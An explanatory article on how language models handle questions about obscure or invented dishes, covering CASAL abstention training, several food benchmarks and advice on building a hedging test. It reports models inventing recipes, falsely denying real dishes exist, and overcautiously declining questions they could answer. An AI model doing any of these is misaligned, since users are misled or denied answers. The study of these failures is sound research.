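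Questions about invented things can have the same form as questions about real ones. An informal experiment posted on a web forum compared questions about water on Earth with questions about water on a fictional planet, using Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The experiment measured the total probability of words such as "unknown" and "fictional" after each layer, by converting the model's internal state into word probabilities. For the fictional planet, this total rose sharply at one layer (the eleventh in Llama, the eighth in Qwen) and fell again in later layers.

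That pattern looks like a signal of doubt that forms inside the models and is then lost, but the evidence is only suggestive. The experiment used a handful of prompts, and the list of doubtful words included common ones such as "made" and "up". Replacing one attention head's activity with its activity on the real question lowered the total by about 14% in Llama and 7% in Qwen. Switching off some other heads changed it by a few hundred-thousandths. The Llama head examined most closely also seemed to respond to unfamiliar words. It would respond to a made-up planet name but might not respond to a question in familiar words, such as one about "the dumplings they make in the next valley".

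### Training on the model's own gaps

A better test starts from real facts and sorts them by whether the model gets them right. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta to develop a training method called CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning), using Llama 3.1 8B for the text experiments.

The researchers asked the model each question ten times. They labelled a question known if at least seven answers were right and unknown if at least seven were not, and they set aside the rest. The model may never have stored the fact needed to answer an unknown question, or it may have stored the fact but be unable to recall it. The difference hardly matters for deciding whether to abstain, because the model would probably get the question wrong either way.

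Next they recorded the model's internal activity in a middle layer at the last token of the question, before the model answered. They averaged this activity separately over the known and unknown questions, then subtracted the known average from the unknown one to get a direction from "known" to "unknown". For each question they calculated a shifted version of the activity, moved further toward "unknown" for unknown questions and further toward "known" for known ones. They then trained part of that layer to produce the shifted activity itself, which exaggerates a difference the model already has.

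One of their collections was PopQA, which has short questions about such things as capitals, film directors and people's birthplaces. The researchers trained on one group of its questions and tested on another:

| PopQA, test group | Before CASAL | After CASAL |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown questions: abstained | 26% | 77% |
| Known questions: abstained | 18% | 19% |
| Known questions: answer contained the right fact | 91% | 84% |

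Before training, the model abstained almost as often on questions it knew the answer to as on questions it didn't. Afterwards it abstained about four times as often on the unknown ones, including questions it had not trained on. It could only do that if something in how it processed a question already correlated with not having the answer.

That something might be a crude cue, such as the type of question. Llama 3.1 8B knew 508 of the 645 capitals in PopQA but only 33 of the 584 birthplaces, so declining every birthplace question would be a fairly good policy. But the cue can't explain the whole result. According to the paper's counts for the full collection, a rule based only on the type of question would have to decline about 47% of the known questions to catch 77% of the unknown ones, whereas the trained model declined 19% of the known questions.

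The fame of the subject is harder to rule out. A model's internal signal may reflect an unfamiliar name rather than a missing fact. For the nettle dumpling the two would usually coincide, because a dish that appears on a handful of pages has a rare name. But a model could lack an obscure detail about a famous dish, such as the village where a cook first made it, and a signal based on familiarity would then favour answering. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies that found parts of models that respond to familiar names and produce hallucinations when they misfire.

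CASAL's main advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is that it needs fewer examples. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on the same known and unknown questions with each method, it attempted 24.0% of the unknown PopQA test questions after ordinary fine-tuning and 23.4% after CASAL. But CASAL needed only 640 examples to match what the usual methods achieved with 12,800. This would suit a specialised domain, where checked questions are expensive to write.

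The method also carried over between collections, though it's hard to tell how well. After training on TriviaQA, the model attempted 11.7% of the unknown questions in a collection about songs, films, cities and players. The paper reports 50.7% before training, but it gives exactly the same figure and accuracy for TriviaQA, which looks like a copying error.

The grading is cruder than the training because it counts a reply as an abstention if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "difficult to" and "do not have". An answer such as "Nettles are difficult to pick, so cooks use spinach" would therefore count as an abstention. In the table above, abstentions and right answers on known questions add up to 109% before training, so at least 9% of those replies must have counted as both. This flaw is unlikely to explain the large change on unknown questions, but it might explain small differences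 between methods.

### The split on food questions

Yang and colleagues also applied CASAL to food, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 that accepts images. The questions came from WorldCuisines, which pairs photographs of dishes with questions such as what people in France call the dish. Of 27,000 items in English, they classed 2,281 (8%) as known to the model and 23,964 (89%) as unknown, with the rest in between.

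Before training, the model abstained on 28% of the dishes it could not name and 14% of those it could. After CASAL, it abstained much more often on the unknown dishes (67%), but also more often on the known ones (25%). Accuracy on known dishes rose from 77% to 90%. Added to the 25% abstention rate, this again exceeds 100%, so some replies must have named the dish while also hedging or declining to answer.

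This experiment is the closest to the dumpling question because it uses real dishes, but it shows them in photographs. A model that fails on a picture of a dumpling may have learned the recipe but not recognise the dish, and the known and unknown labels don't separate missing knowledge from failed recognition. An internal sign that a picture is hard to identify would be enough to produce the result.

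A correct name also doesn't make the rest of a reply reliable. The paper includes several of the trained model's replies to one photograph from the known group. They all identify the dish as bratwurst, but the side is red cabbage in one reply, mustard and cheese in another, and sauerkraut in another. These details don't affect the score because the grader checks for the correct name.

A more direct test would leave out the photographs and ask in plain text for the main filling of several hundred dumplings, some famous and some local. Because every question would be of the same type, question type could not serve as a cue. The tester could label each dish using ten sampled answers, as Yang and colleagues did, and check whether the margin separates the two groups before any training. Adding obscure questions about the famous dumplings would show whether the model detects a missing fact or only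 an unfamiliar name.

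## What models get wrong about food, compared with general benchmarks

Svíčková is a Czech dish of beef in a cream sauce. Cooks leave the meat whole and slice it just before serving. When researchers asked Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, for the recipe, the recipe it generated had the meat cut into cubes. *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that the model lacked the knowledge. Many beef stews use cubed meat, so the instruction sounds right to anyone who has never made the dish.

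Models have many chances to make errors like this one about food, because almost every region has its own dishes and people have written very little about many of them. Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024), in *You are what you eat?*, collected 765 dishes from volunteers around the world, and at least 415 of these were missing from comparable datasets that other researchers had compiled from the web. A model can still produce a plausible answer about such a dish, because most dishes share ingredients and methods with better-documented ones.

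Food names can also mislead. For *CulturalMenuBench*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a test from recipes on a Chinese cooking site and at first filed "Mexican bread", a category of Chinese bakery goods, under Mexican cuisine. If people who study food make this mistake, a model that has seen the name a few times probably will too.

Besides rarity, the language and format of a question affect whether models answer correctly. The food studies provide more evidence about these effects than about whether models hedge.

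### Rare dishes and misleading mentions

Magomere and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, all of which are now old. They gave each model the local name of a dish and asked for its country. In a separate question, they gave the name and the country and asked for up to ten ingredients. They used the volunteers' answers as the reference.

| | Africa (512 dishes) | Asia (172) | Europe (58) |
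|---|---|---|---|
| Right country, Llama 3 8B | 45% | 93% | 87% |
| Right country, Llama 3 70B | 50% | 92% | 79% |
| Right country, GPT-3.5 | 61% | 96% | 91% |
| Ingredient overlap, Llama 3 8B | 30% | 30% | 31% |
| Ingredient overlap, Llama 3 70B | 33% | 38% | 34% |
| Ingredient overlap, GPT-3.5 | 34% | 40% | 32% |

The table shows that Llama 3 8B named the right country for African dishes about half as often as for Asian ones, but its ingredient lists were of equal quality for both.

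The name of a dish often reveals its country, which may be part of the explanation. A model that recognises Japanese can answer "Japan" without knowing the dish, but a dish with a Swahili name could come from Kenya, Tanzania or several other countries. The question about African dishes may therefore have been harder in itself.

The ingredient score divides the number of ingredients on both lists by the number of different ingredients across the two. If a volunteer lists six ingredients and the model lists ten, four of them matching, the score is 4 / 12, or 33%, so a fairly good answer can score no better than the averages in the table. A list of onion, oil, salt and garlic would also score above zero for dishes from almost anywhere in the world. The equal scores are therefore weak evidence that the model knew African and Asian dishes equally well.

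Measuring how rarity affects the answers requires counting how often dishes appear in training text. Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?*, did this for dishes from the former Soviet states. Their dataset, BORSch, contains 1,147 dishes with Russian names and 823 with Ukrainian names. Wikidata, the structured database related to Wikipedia, supplied only 119 Russian-language dishes from the region, so they searched web text for phrases that often come before a dish's name, such as "recipe of", and had people check the results. WorldCuisines, the collection behind CASAL's food questions, covers only about a fifth of BORSch's dishes from Russia and Ukraine.

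They asked Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B where the dishes come from. Then they searched mC4, an open collection of web text from 2019 and earlier, for documents that mention both a dish and a country. For each dish they calculated:

- the number of documents that mention it with a right country
- the share of right countries among all the documents that mention it with any country

Accuracy rose with both figures, but more steeply with the share. Suppose one dish appears in 1,000 documents with its own country and 9,000 with other countries, while another appears in only 100 documents, nearly all with its own country. The second dish could well be easier, although it is far rarer.

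Even a model with plenty of storage capacity can learn the wrong association if a dish repeatedly appears beside the wrong country in its training text. Lavrouk and colleagues read 400 such mismatched sentences in each of three languages. In Russian and Ukrainian, many of the mismatches came from faulty extraction of text from web pages, which was not a significant problem in English.

The result is a correlation, and mC4 is only a proxy for the two models' training text. Neither model is small. A smaller model would presumably train on the same misleading text and have less capacity to store the exceptions, but this experiment didn't test that.

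### The language of the question

Lavrouk and colleagues found that the models named Russia too often when asked in Russian, and Ukraine too often when asked in Ukrainian. The comparison used 433 dishes with names in both languages, so the difference can't come from one set of dishes being rarer. The excess was larger in Russian.

The effect is easiest to see in dishes that come from both countries, which make up 35% of the 433 dishes. For these, models tended to mention whichever country matched the language of the question. Neither answer is false, but users get a different account of the dish's history depending on which language they ask in.

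One of the paper's examples is kivirma, a pastry from Gagauzia, a region of Moldova where many people speak Russian. When asked about it in Russian, several popular chatbots each named a different post-Soviet country, and none named Moldova. Each answer would have looked reasonable on its own.

Another language effect comes from mixed speech. Many people in Ukraine use surzhyk, which combines Ukrainian and Russian, and the Ukrainian and Russian names of a dish in BORSch differ by only 2.3 characters on average. In Ukrainian web text, 41% of mentions of these dishes used the Russian name. Models did worst on the origin question when the two names appeared about equally often in the Ukrainian text, though this effect was clear for Qwen and only faint for Llama. A model may learn less from mentions split between two spellings than from the same number under one name.

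How well a model identifies a dish's origin is also a poor guide to what else it knows about the dish. Lavrouk and colleagues asked the models to describe what each dish looks like, removed its name from the description, and had an image generator draw the result. They then measured how closely the drawing resembled real photographs. These scores correlated only weakly with the origin scores. Descriptions written in Russian were better than those in Ukrainian, even for dishes from Ukraine.

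In *Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?*, Zhou, Karidi and colleagues (2024) tested models on the ingredients of dishes in six languages. They took 33,600 dish entries from Wikidata and wrote sentences such as "[dish] is a dish made with [ingredient]". Each model ranked all the candidate ingredients by the probability it assigned to each in the [ingredient] slot.

Models score higher when they rank the ingredients listed in Wikidata near the top. Suppose Wikidata lists tofu and chilli bean paste for mapo tofu, and the model ranks tofu first, minced pork second and chilli bean paste third. The share of correct ingredients is 1/1 as far as tofu and 2/3 as far as chilli bean paste, and the score is the average of the two, 83%. Including minced pork lowers the score by 17 points, although many cooks put it in.

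Given English sentences, Llama 3 scored 38% on Indian dishes, 37% on American ones, 30% on Italian ones and 25% on Japanese ones. Always guessing the ten most common ingredients scored between 9% and 18% on the same dishes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models favour food knowledge from the United States. They also note that English is an official language in both of the countries with consistently high scores, which suggests that the language of the prompt matters. But language can't be the whole explanation, because British dishes scored only 32%.

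These scores don't estimate how often a model would give a user a false ingredient. Wikidata lists only about two ingredients per dish, and the researchers acknowledge that its lists are incomplete and that cooks substitute one cheese for another. They therefore added a manual evaluation that accepts reasonable substitutes and traditional ingredients missing from Wikidata.

Models also retrieved a dish's ingredients better when the prompt named its country, as in "In China, mapo tofu is a dish made with...". Test results for the same dish can therefore depend on whether the prompt mentions where it comes from.

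Developers can also try to fill the gap with local text. *Jais 2* (2026) describes two Arabic-centred models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, whose training data included more than 600 billion Arabic tokens. The developers also made Arabic cuisine a separate fine-tuning task and report strong results on a cuisine benchmark.

That approach could make the 8-billion-parameter model less cautious. Training on recipes that the base model had not learned in pretraining might teach it to stop declining to answer, as training on unknown claims did in Becker and colleagues' experiment. A good score on familiar Arabic dishes would not reveal this, because the damage would appear in questions about dishes the model never learned.

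### Recipes that drift towards better-known cuisines

A short question about a food's origin tests only one fact, while a recipe contains dozens. When a model writes a recipe, it can fill in the facts it doesn't know with details from the closest well-known cuisine.

In *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026) tested eight models on 500 dishes. For each dish, they had real recipes from its country of origin and versions by people in other countries, such as a Jamaican version of Moroccan couscous. They asked the models for the same versions, with instructions like "Create a traditional Jamaican version of this recipe". Only two of the models, Phi-4-multimodal and Orion-14B, are small, and Orion produced far fewer usable recipes than the others, so the study gives little information about how small and large models differ.

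The researchers then checked which country the model put in the recipe's title. When the request named no country, 25–50% of the attributions were wrong, depending on the model. When the request did name one, 15–40% were wrong. The models often replaced Taiwan and Japan with China, Spain with Italy or Mexico, and Tunisia with Morocco.

These substitutions follow the same pattern as the spinach dumpling. The model replaces something less common with something similar and better known, usually from the same part of the world, and the title gives no sign of the change. Image generators make similar substitutions. Magomere and colleagues report that DALL-E 2 often drew soups, stews or curries for Nigerian and Kenyan dishes that are none of these.

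But the 25–50% figure is not a rate of false statements, because many of the requests asked for a "novel", "surprising" or "creative" version of a dish. A recipe called "Korean tacos", written for someone who wanted a surprising taco, names a country other than Mexico but does not imply that tacos come from Korea. Titles written in response to requests for "authentic" or "traditional" dishes would be better evidence of errors about a dish's origin.

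Errors in the second group are harder to excuse because the request named the country, but a setting in the experiment might have caused some of them. The researchers applied a fairly strong penalty to repeated tokens to prevent repetitive text. In their software, such a penalty usually covers words in both the request and the reply. It could have made a model less likely to write "Tunisian" in the title because the word had already appeared in the instruction. Running the same requests without the penalty would show how much of the error remains.

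The penalty could also have affected another result, that models often failed to use the ingredients they had listed in their cooking instructions. When asked for a foreign version of the dish, some models properly used less than 20% of their listed ingredients.

Human cooks who adapted a dish kept nearly all of its core ingredients, while most models dropped many of them. Across countries, the models' recipes converged on onion, garlic, salt, pepper, oil, sugar and flour, and tended to omit more specific ingredients such as semolina or cassava flour. The models kept the smallest share of the original ingredients in dishes from East Asia and South America. A cook following one of these recipes might make a pleasant meal that is not the dish they asked for.

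### Picking an answer and judging one

CulturalMenuBench tests food knowledge by having models match pictures with names, ingredients, instructions or cuisines. Zeng and colleagues selected 587 dishes with photographs of the finished dish and of each cooking step. In the multiple-choice version, a model picks one of four options. In the yes/no version, it judges whether a single pairing is correct. Half of the pairings are correct.

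The last two columns of this table correct for guessing with the formula (accuracy − chance) / (100% − chance), where chance is 25% for multiple choice and 50% for yes/no.

| Model | Multiple choice | Yes/no | Multiple choice, corrected | Yes/no, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.2% | 68.9% | 76% | 38% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.7% | 76.1% | 93% | 52% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.4% | 64.4% | 85% | 29% |
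| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.2% | 72.5% | 95% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4% | 81.4% | 94% | 63% |

Claude Opus 4.6, a large model from Anthropic, looks close to perfect in one question format and unreliable in the other. Blind guessing should succeed more often on yes/no questions, so correcting for guessing makes the model's drop larger. Five people who answered a sample of 350 questions averaged 87%.

Zeng and colleagues describe this as a gap between having knowledge and applying it. A simpler explanation is that the formats require different decisions. A model given four options only has to find the pairing that fits best, which it can do by ruling out the others, while a model given one pairing has to decide whether the fit is good enough. A model that answers yes too readily could do very well on the first task and badly on the second.

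That second decision resembles the one behind a hallucination. When someone asks about the nettle dumpling, "spinach" may be the model's best candidate but still not be good enough to assert. However, accuracy on yes/no questions doesn't show whether Claude accepted many wrong pairings, which would be the worrying case, or rejected many right ones.

Comparing formats can't establish whether the difficulty comes from the format or the material, so the researchers also ran a test that kept the format constant. Models had to assign Chinese dishes to one of four regional cuisines, and no model got more than 56% right. Accuracy was 78% for Sichuan dishes and 19% for Anhui dishes, which is below chance. The difficulty here must come from the material. Sichuan food is both famous and visually distinctive, so the result doesn't show whether fame or appearance matters more.

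Part of the difficulty came from the photographs. Models scored 7–18 points higher when given only the name of a dish than when given only its picture. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had the knowledge but failed to recall it from the image. However, a name can also contain a clue to the region, which would let a model answer with less knowledge. Either way, scores on photographs probably underestimate how well a model would do on a text-only test.

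Small models don't seem more sensitive to question format than large ones. GPT-5 Mini lost 18.6 points between multiple choice and yes/no, and the full GPT-5 lost 18.2. GPT-5 Nano lost only 13.3, mainly because it started from a lower score.

### Denying that a real dish exists

The errors so far involve saying too much about a dish. In 2024, Magomere and colleagues also found the opposite failure, in which models described real dishes as made up. They asked each model "What do you know about" a dish from a given country and searched the replies for phrases that suggest confusion. The table gives the results for African dishes.

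| Phrases in the reply | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sorry", "unfortunately" and similar | 8.1% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| "I don't know", "not sure", "not a known" and similar | 6.2% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| "fictional", "made-up", "not exist" and similar | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| "guess", "speculate" and similar | 0% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

The third row worried the researchers most. The larger Llama model more often answered that real dishes did not exist, although it was slightly better than the smaller one at naming their countries. They suggest the larger model may have become overconfident.

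That comparison is based on very few replies. The researchers ran the 70-billion-parameter model only once, so 1.2% of 512 dishes is six replies. They ran the smaller model five times, so its 0.7% is about 19 replies out of 2,560. The difference is well within the margin of error. Adding the other continents brings the totals to ten replies out of 795 for the larger model and about 22 out of 3,975 for the smaller one, which is more suggestive but still weak evidence.

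The difference is clearer in the second row, where Llama 3 8B used phrases expressing ignorance about three times as often as Llama 3 70B. This may be due to the larger model's better knowledge of the dishes, but its lead on the country question was only five points, so that seems unlikely to explain all of the difference.

A phrase-matching program can confuse "I don't know this dish", which is an abstention, with "this dish doesn't exist", which is a false assertion. A user who believes the false assertion may stop looking for the recipe.

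Some replies combined several kinds of response. When asked about aliwa tizalfawen, a dish from Algeria, Llama 3 8B replied that it wasn't familiar with the name and that the dish seemed to be fictional. It then described a stew of lamb or beef with saffron, dates and apricots from the mountains of Kabylie, and added that this description was fictional. The reply contains an admission of ignorance, a false denial and an invented recipe, but a phrase search would record only some of these.

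Phrase searches can also produce false positives. The list for the second row includes "not widely known", which would match a confident statement that a dish is not widely known outside Uganda. In the svíčková study, Mixtral began one reply to a request for a detailed walkthrough of the dish with "I don't know how to make svíčková." The paper gives this apparent abstention as an example of the model misunderstanding the prompt, because Mixtral sometimes continued a request or answered it like a letter instead of carrying it out.

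A model can lower its false acceptance rate on invented dishes by treating every unfamiliar name as fiction, but it would then deny the existence of obscure real dishes, such as a dumpling local to one valley. The false acceptance rate is therefore only informative alongside the share of equally obscure real dishes that the model denies.

### How food compares with general tests

Models have no single error rate on general knowledge to compare with their error rate on food. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) broke models' replies into individual facts and checked them automatically in nine domains, including programming and scientific references. The share of false facts ranged from 4% to 86% depending on the domain. The share for food could fall almost anywhere in that range, and it would be very different for famous dishes than for village dishes.

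Food questions also tend to have less definite answers than general ones. Each SimpleQA question is meant to have a single answer, but in BORSch, 20% of the dishes with Russian names and 27% of those with Ukrainian names have more than one country of origin. Chak-chak, a sweet made across Central Asia and by Tatars and Bashkirs in Russia, has five.

BORSch scores such answers by overlap with the reference, so a model that replies "Russia" for chak-chak gets 1/5 for a true but incomplete answer. Some of the apparent weakness of models on food therefore comes from the references and the scoring. Other answers are actually wrong, such as "cut the meat into cubes", which is wrong by any Czech recipe.

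The largest difference is that SimpleQA records when a model declines to answer, and most of the food studies don't. Their designs remove hedges and abstentions in several ways:

- Magomere and colleagues told models to reply with "just the country name".
- Lavrouk and colleagues allowed free replies but extracted only the countries, so "possibly Moldova" and "Moldova" score the same, and "I don't know" scores as badly as a wrong country.
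- Zhou and colleagues ranked ingredients by probability, and a ranking always has a first place.
- CulturalMenuBench requires a choice, even if the model has no idea.

These are sensible designs for measuring what a model knows. They can't show whether it would have warned the user.

The table of phrases above is the closest available measure of how often models hedge about food. For Llama 3 8B and African dishes, its four rows add up to 8%, and some replies probably matched more than one row, so at least 92% of the descriptions contained none of the phrases. Yet the same model named the wrong country for 55% of these dishes when given only their names. It seems to have used an ordinary, confident tone to describe many dishes that it didn't know.

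That conclusion needs some caution. The description prompt named the country, which may have helped, and a model can know a dish's ingredients without knowing its origin. Nobody checked whether the descriptions were true. The list of phrases also omits mild hedges such as "might" and "typically", so it doesn't give a full hedging rate.

For comparison, before any special training, Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly later model, abstained on 26% of the PopQA questions it didn't know. Models may be less cautious about cuisine than about film directors and birthplaces. But the difference could equally come from the prompts, since PopQA asks for a single fact and "reply with a description of the dish" invites a paragraph. The two studies also searched for different phrases.

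Small models differ greatly in how often they decline general questions, as o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA. The same models would probably differ on food questions too, because the habit of answering or declining seems to come largely from post-training rather than from the subject. This is an inference from general tests, since these food studies mostly measure accuracy and none compares how often current small models hedge or abstain on the same food questions.

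## Writing and grading a test for a specialised domain

Most food studies discard abstentions and hedges, so testing whether a small model expresses uncertainty requires a new test. Two hundred short questions are enough for a first attempt, with 160 about real dishes and 40 about invented ones. The questions about real dishes show what a model does when it lacks a fact, and the others show whether it will describe a dish that doesn't exist.

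### Real dishes and their answers

The first step is to write the answer key. Jackson and colleagues took the facts in AA-Omniscience from official documentation and well-recognised publications, but a village dumpling has no official documentation. The nearest equivalents are regional cookbooks, registers of protected food names and people who grew up eating the dish. Recipe websites are weaker sources because their authors often adapt dishes, and a language model may have written some of the newer pages.

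Each answer needs two sources that did not copy from each other. Even then, some questions will be faulty. After two trainers had agreed on every answer in SimpleQA, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions. The third trainer disagreed on 5.6% of them, and half of those disagreements came from a flaw in the question, such as ambiguity or conflicting websites. Cooks probably disagree more than reference works do. This test has only 160 questions, so a third person can check them all.

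Next, before running any model, the tester sorts the dishes by how well known they are. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) took 50 questions from each tenth of PopQA's popularity ranking. No such ranking exists for most dishes, but a tester can count the web pages that mention each one, as Lavrouk and colleagues did. About 60 well-known dishes and 100 rare ones would be a reasonable split. The well-known dishes show whether a model declines questions it could answer, and the rare ones supply most of the misses.

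Using models' answers to select hard questions, as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience did, inflates error rates, especially for the models used for the selection. Questions about rare dishes should be hard enough for small models without this filtering.

### Dishes that don't exist

It is hard to prove that a dish doesn't exist, because much of the world's cooking has never reached the web. Comparable datasets lacked many of the dishes that Magomere and colleagues collected, so a name's absence from a database proves little. Changing a real name slightly is also risky, because the result may be another real dish. For example, dropping the last letter of khinkali, the Georgian dumpling, gives khinkal, a dish from Dagestan.

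A tester can reduce the risk with a few steps:

1. Make up a name that follows the spelling patterns of real dishes from the region.
2. Search for the exact name, in the local script and in other likely spellings.
3. Look for it in dish collections such as WorldCuisines and BORSch.
4. Ask two people who speak the language whether they know the dish and whether the word means anything else.
5. Discard the name after any match, or if it is only a letter or two away from a real dish.

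The last rule also prevents unfair grades. A model that describes khinkali when someone asks about "khinkalli" may have corrected a typo, which is what most users would want.

The invented names should look no stranger than those of the rare real dishes. Otherwise a model could reject them for their spelling alone, and the false acceptance rate would be too low. The questions about real and invented dishes should have the same wording, and each should start a new conversation so that one reply can't influence the next.

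The tester should keep most of the questions private. Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of theirs, to keep the rest out of model development. The names of invented dishes need even more protection, because any web page that mentions one may end up in the next model's training text.

### Questions with one right answer

Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to revise or remove ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the revised version specifies the court and the year. They also removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because it tests knowledge of one document rather than of programming.

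Food questions need similar changes:

| First draft | Problem | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Where does chak-chak come from? | Five countries are right | Accept any of the five, or drop the question |
| What goes into the valley's dumpling? | Flour, salt and onion are also right | Apart from onion and seasoning, what is the main filling? |
| How do cooks cut the meat for svíčková? | They slice it, but only after cooking | In what form does the meat go into the pot? |
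| On what page does the regional cookbook describe it? | Tests knowledge of one book | Drop the question |

The tester also has to decide whether to name the country in the questions. Zhou and colleagues found that models retrieved ingredients better when the prompt included the country, so either all the questions should name it or none should.

### Open answers and multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but a model that has to choose between nettles, spinach, pumpkin and cheese can't decline.

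The effect of adding an "Unknown" option depends heavily on the format, so it doesn't solve the problem. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added one to true/false logic puzzles and to questions with four options. On the true/false puzzles, three models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

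Ling and colleagues conclude that models abstain on puzzles they can solve. When the researchers removed the option to abstain and asked again, the models answered about 66% of those puzzles correctly. But guessing would get 50% right, which suggests that the models could solve about a third of the puzzles and guessed the rest. Many of the abstentions were therefore reasonable.

With four options, the models rarely chose "Unknown", even when they could not answer correctly. On LogiQA, a reasoning test, GPT-5.4-nano, from OpenAI's smallest tier, answered only about half of the questions correctly, chose "Unknown" for 5.6% and answered about 44% wrongly. Most of the tests measured reasoning, so the effect could differ for questions about dishes, but an abstention rate from a closed format reflects the format as well as the model.

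A multiple-choice test can also leave out the right answer, which is the closest equivalent to asking about an invented dish. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) does this with two instructions. One tells the model to abstain if it is unsure, and the other to abstain if none of the choices is correct. The second instruction reveals that the right answer may be missing, so it tests an easier skill.

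Open answers have weaknesses too. They take more work to grade, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model never learned about the nettle filling or would recognise it in a list. A tester who cares about that difference can ask the missed questions again with four options after the main test.

### Telling a model to guess or to abstain

The instruction given with a question can change the abstention rate more than the choice of model does. AA-Omniscience tells models to make clear when they don't know an answer because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". It also tells them to give just the answer with no explanation, which leaves them little room to express uncertainty.

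Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, now asks models for a single best guess on each of the SimpleQA Verified questions of Haas and colleagues. It introduced the prompt, which begins "This is a guessing game, not a test", in August 2026 after trying nine candidate instructions on 12 models. Without any instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Across the models that Epoch tested again, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%.

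Both instructions suit their purpose. Epoch wants to know which facts a model can produce, and most of that goes unmeasured when the model declines 82% of the questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where declining questions affected a ranking. GPT-5-mini ranks slightly below o4-mini on ordinary SimpleQA, but above it when the prompt states how the test scores errors. Its lower accuracy on the ordinary test therefore seems to come from declining questions rather than from having less knowledge.

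Neither instruction shows what happens when a user just types a question, so a tester should also run a neutral prompt that contains only the question. An instruction can be misleading on its own, as Moon found by testing open models on 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, with and without the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

| Share of questions declined | No instruction | With the line | With the line and a 75% threshold |
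|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 81% | 94% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2% | 23% | 76% |
| Phi-4 14B | 6% | 18% | 40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7% | 52% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 30% | 49% |

The threshold in the last column is an instruction to abstain if the answer is less than 75% likely to be right. OLMo 2 looks like the least cautious model in the table without this instruction and the most cautious with it. A tester who ran only one of these prompts could report either conclusion, depending on which prompt they chose.

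Small changes in wording also affect how often models abstain. Moon's main set consists of 12 checkpoints, which are versions of four small models saved at different stages of post-training. With the threshold stated at 75% and no "I abstain" line, they declined 20% of the questions on average. Two paraphrases of the rule gave 35% and 10%. Asking for a brief reply lowered the share to 9%, while permitting abstention with no threshold gave 55%. Anyone who publishes an abstention rate should therefore publish the exact prompt with it.

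A longer instruction might improve a model's judgement about when to abstain, not just make it abstain more. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tried a system prompt that describes when to decline, for example when a question is nonsensical or makes a false assumption. Models abstained more often but still answered almost as many of the questions that deserved an answer. Such a prompt could help with questions about invented dishes, which falsely assume that the dish exists. It seems less likely to help with questions about rare real dishes, because nothing in them matches the prompt's description.

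Running a food test with three prompts would cover most needs: the neutral prompt, one that permits "I don't know", and one that asks for a guess. The prompts should otherwise be as similar as possible. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses a similar pair of prompts, one that asks for answers only and one that also allows "I don't know".

The guessing run also shows how many questions a model declined but could have answered. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 50%, OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of Moon's 500 questions. When Moon told it never to abstain, it got 32% of those 483 right, so it had declined about 155 questions that it could answer. By contrast, a model that declined 72 dishes and then guessed only three of them correctly would have missed very few correct answers by abstaining.

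### Grading the replies

For a real dish, the grader marks each reply as right, wrong or abstained, and separately notes whether it contains a hedge. A reply claiming that the dish doesn't exist is wrong, and should also get its own mark. For an invented dish, the grader notes whether the model answered as if the dish existed.

A hedged wrong answer has to count as wrong. If graders treated it as an abstention, a model could reduce its error rate to zero by beginning every reply with "I think", without changing any of its claims. Users could still act on the wrong answers.

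Published tests differ in how they grade a guess that follows an admission of ignorance. Under SimpleQA's rule, "I don't know, but it could be spinach" is wrong. AA-Omniscience's grading prompt includes a reply that first admits not knowing who proposed a thought experiment, then suggests two names, and it classes this reply as not attempted because of the admission. By that reasoning, the spinach reply would also be an abstention. The SimpleQA rule seems safer for a food test, since the user will remember "spinach" rather than the admission.

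*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which includes a test of recalling facts from memory, uses "hedging rate" to mean the abstention rate. "Hedged" has a similar meaning in the SimpleQA Verified results.

A test needs rules for numbers and spellings before grading starts. For one question, Wei and colleagues' grading prompt accepts "120k", "124k" and "115k", rejects "113k", and treats "around 100k" as not attempted. AA-Omniscience's prompt requires a match to the last significant figure, yet one of its examples accepts 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres. Both prompts allow obvious misspellings of people's names. A food test should do the same for the names of dishes, because many have several spellings in the Latin alphabet.

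### Checking the graders

Two people should first grade the same 100 replies without seeing each other's grades or knowing which model wrote them. The share on which they agree can look impressive when one grade is very common, because they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

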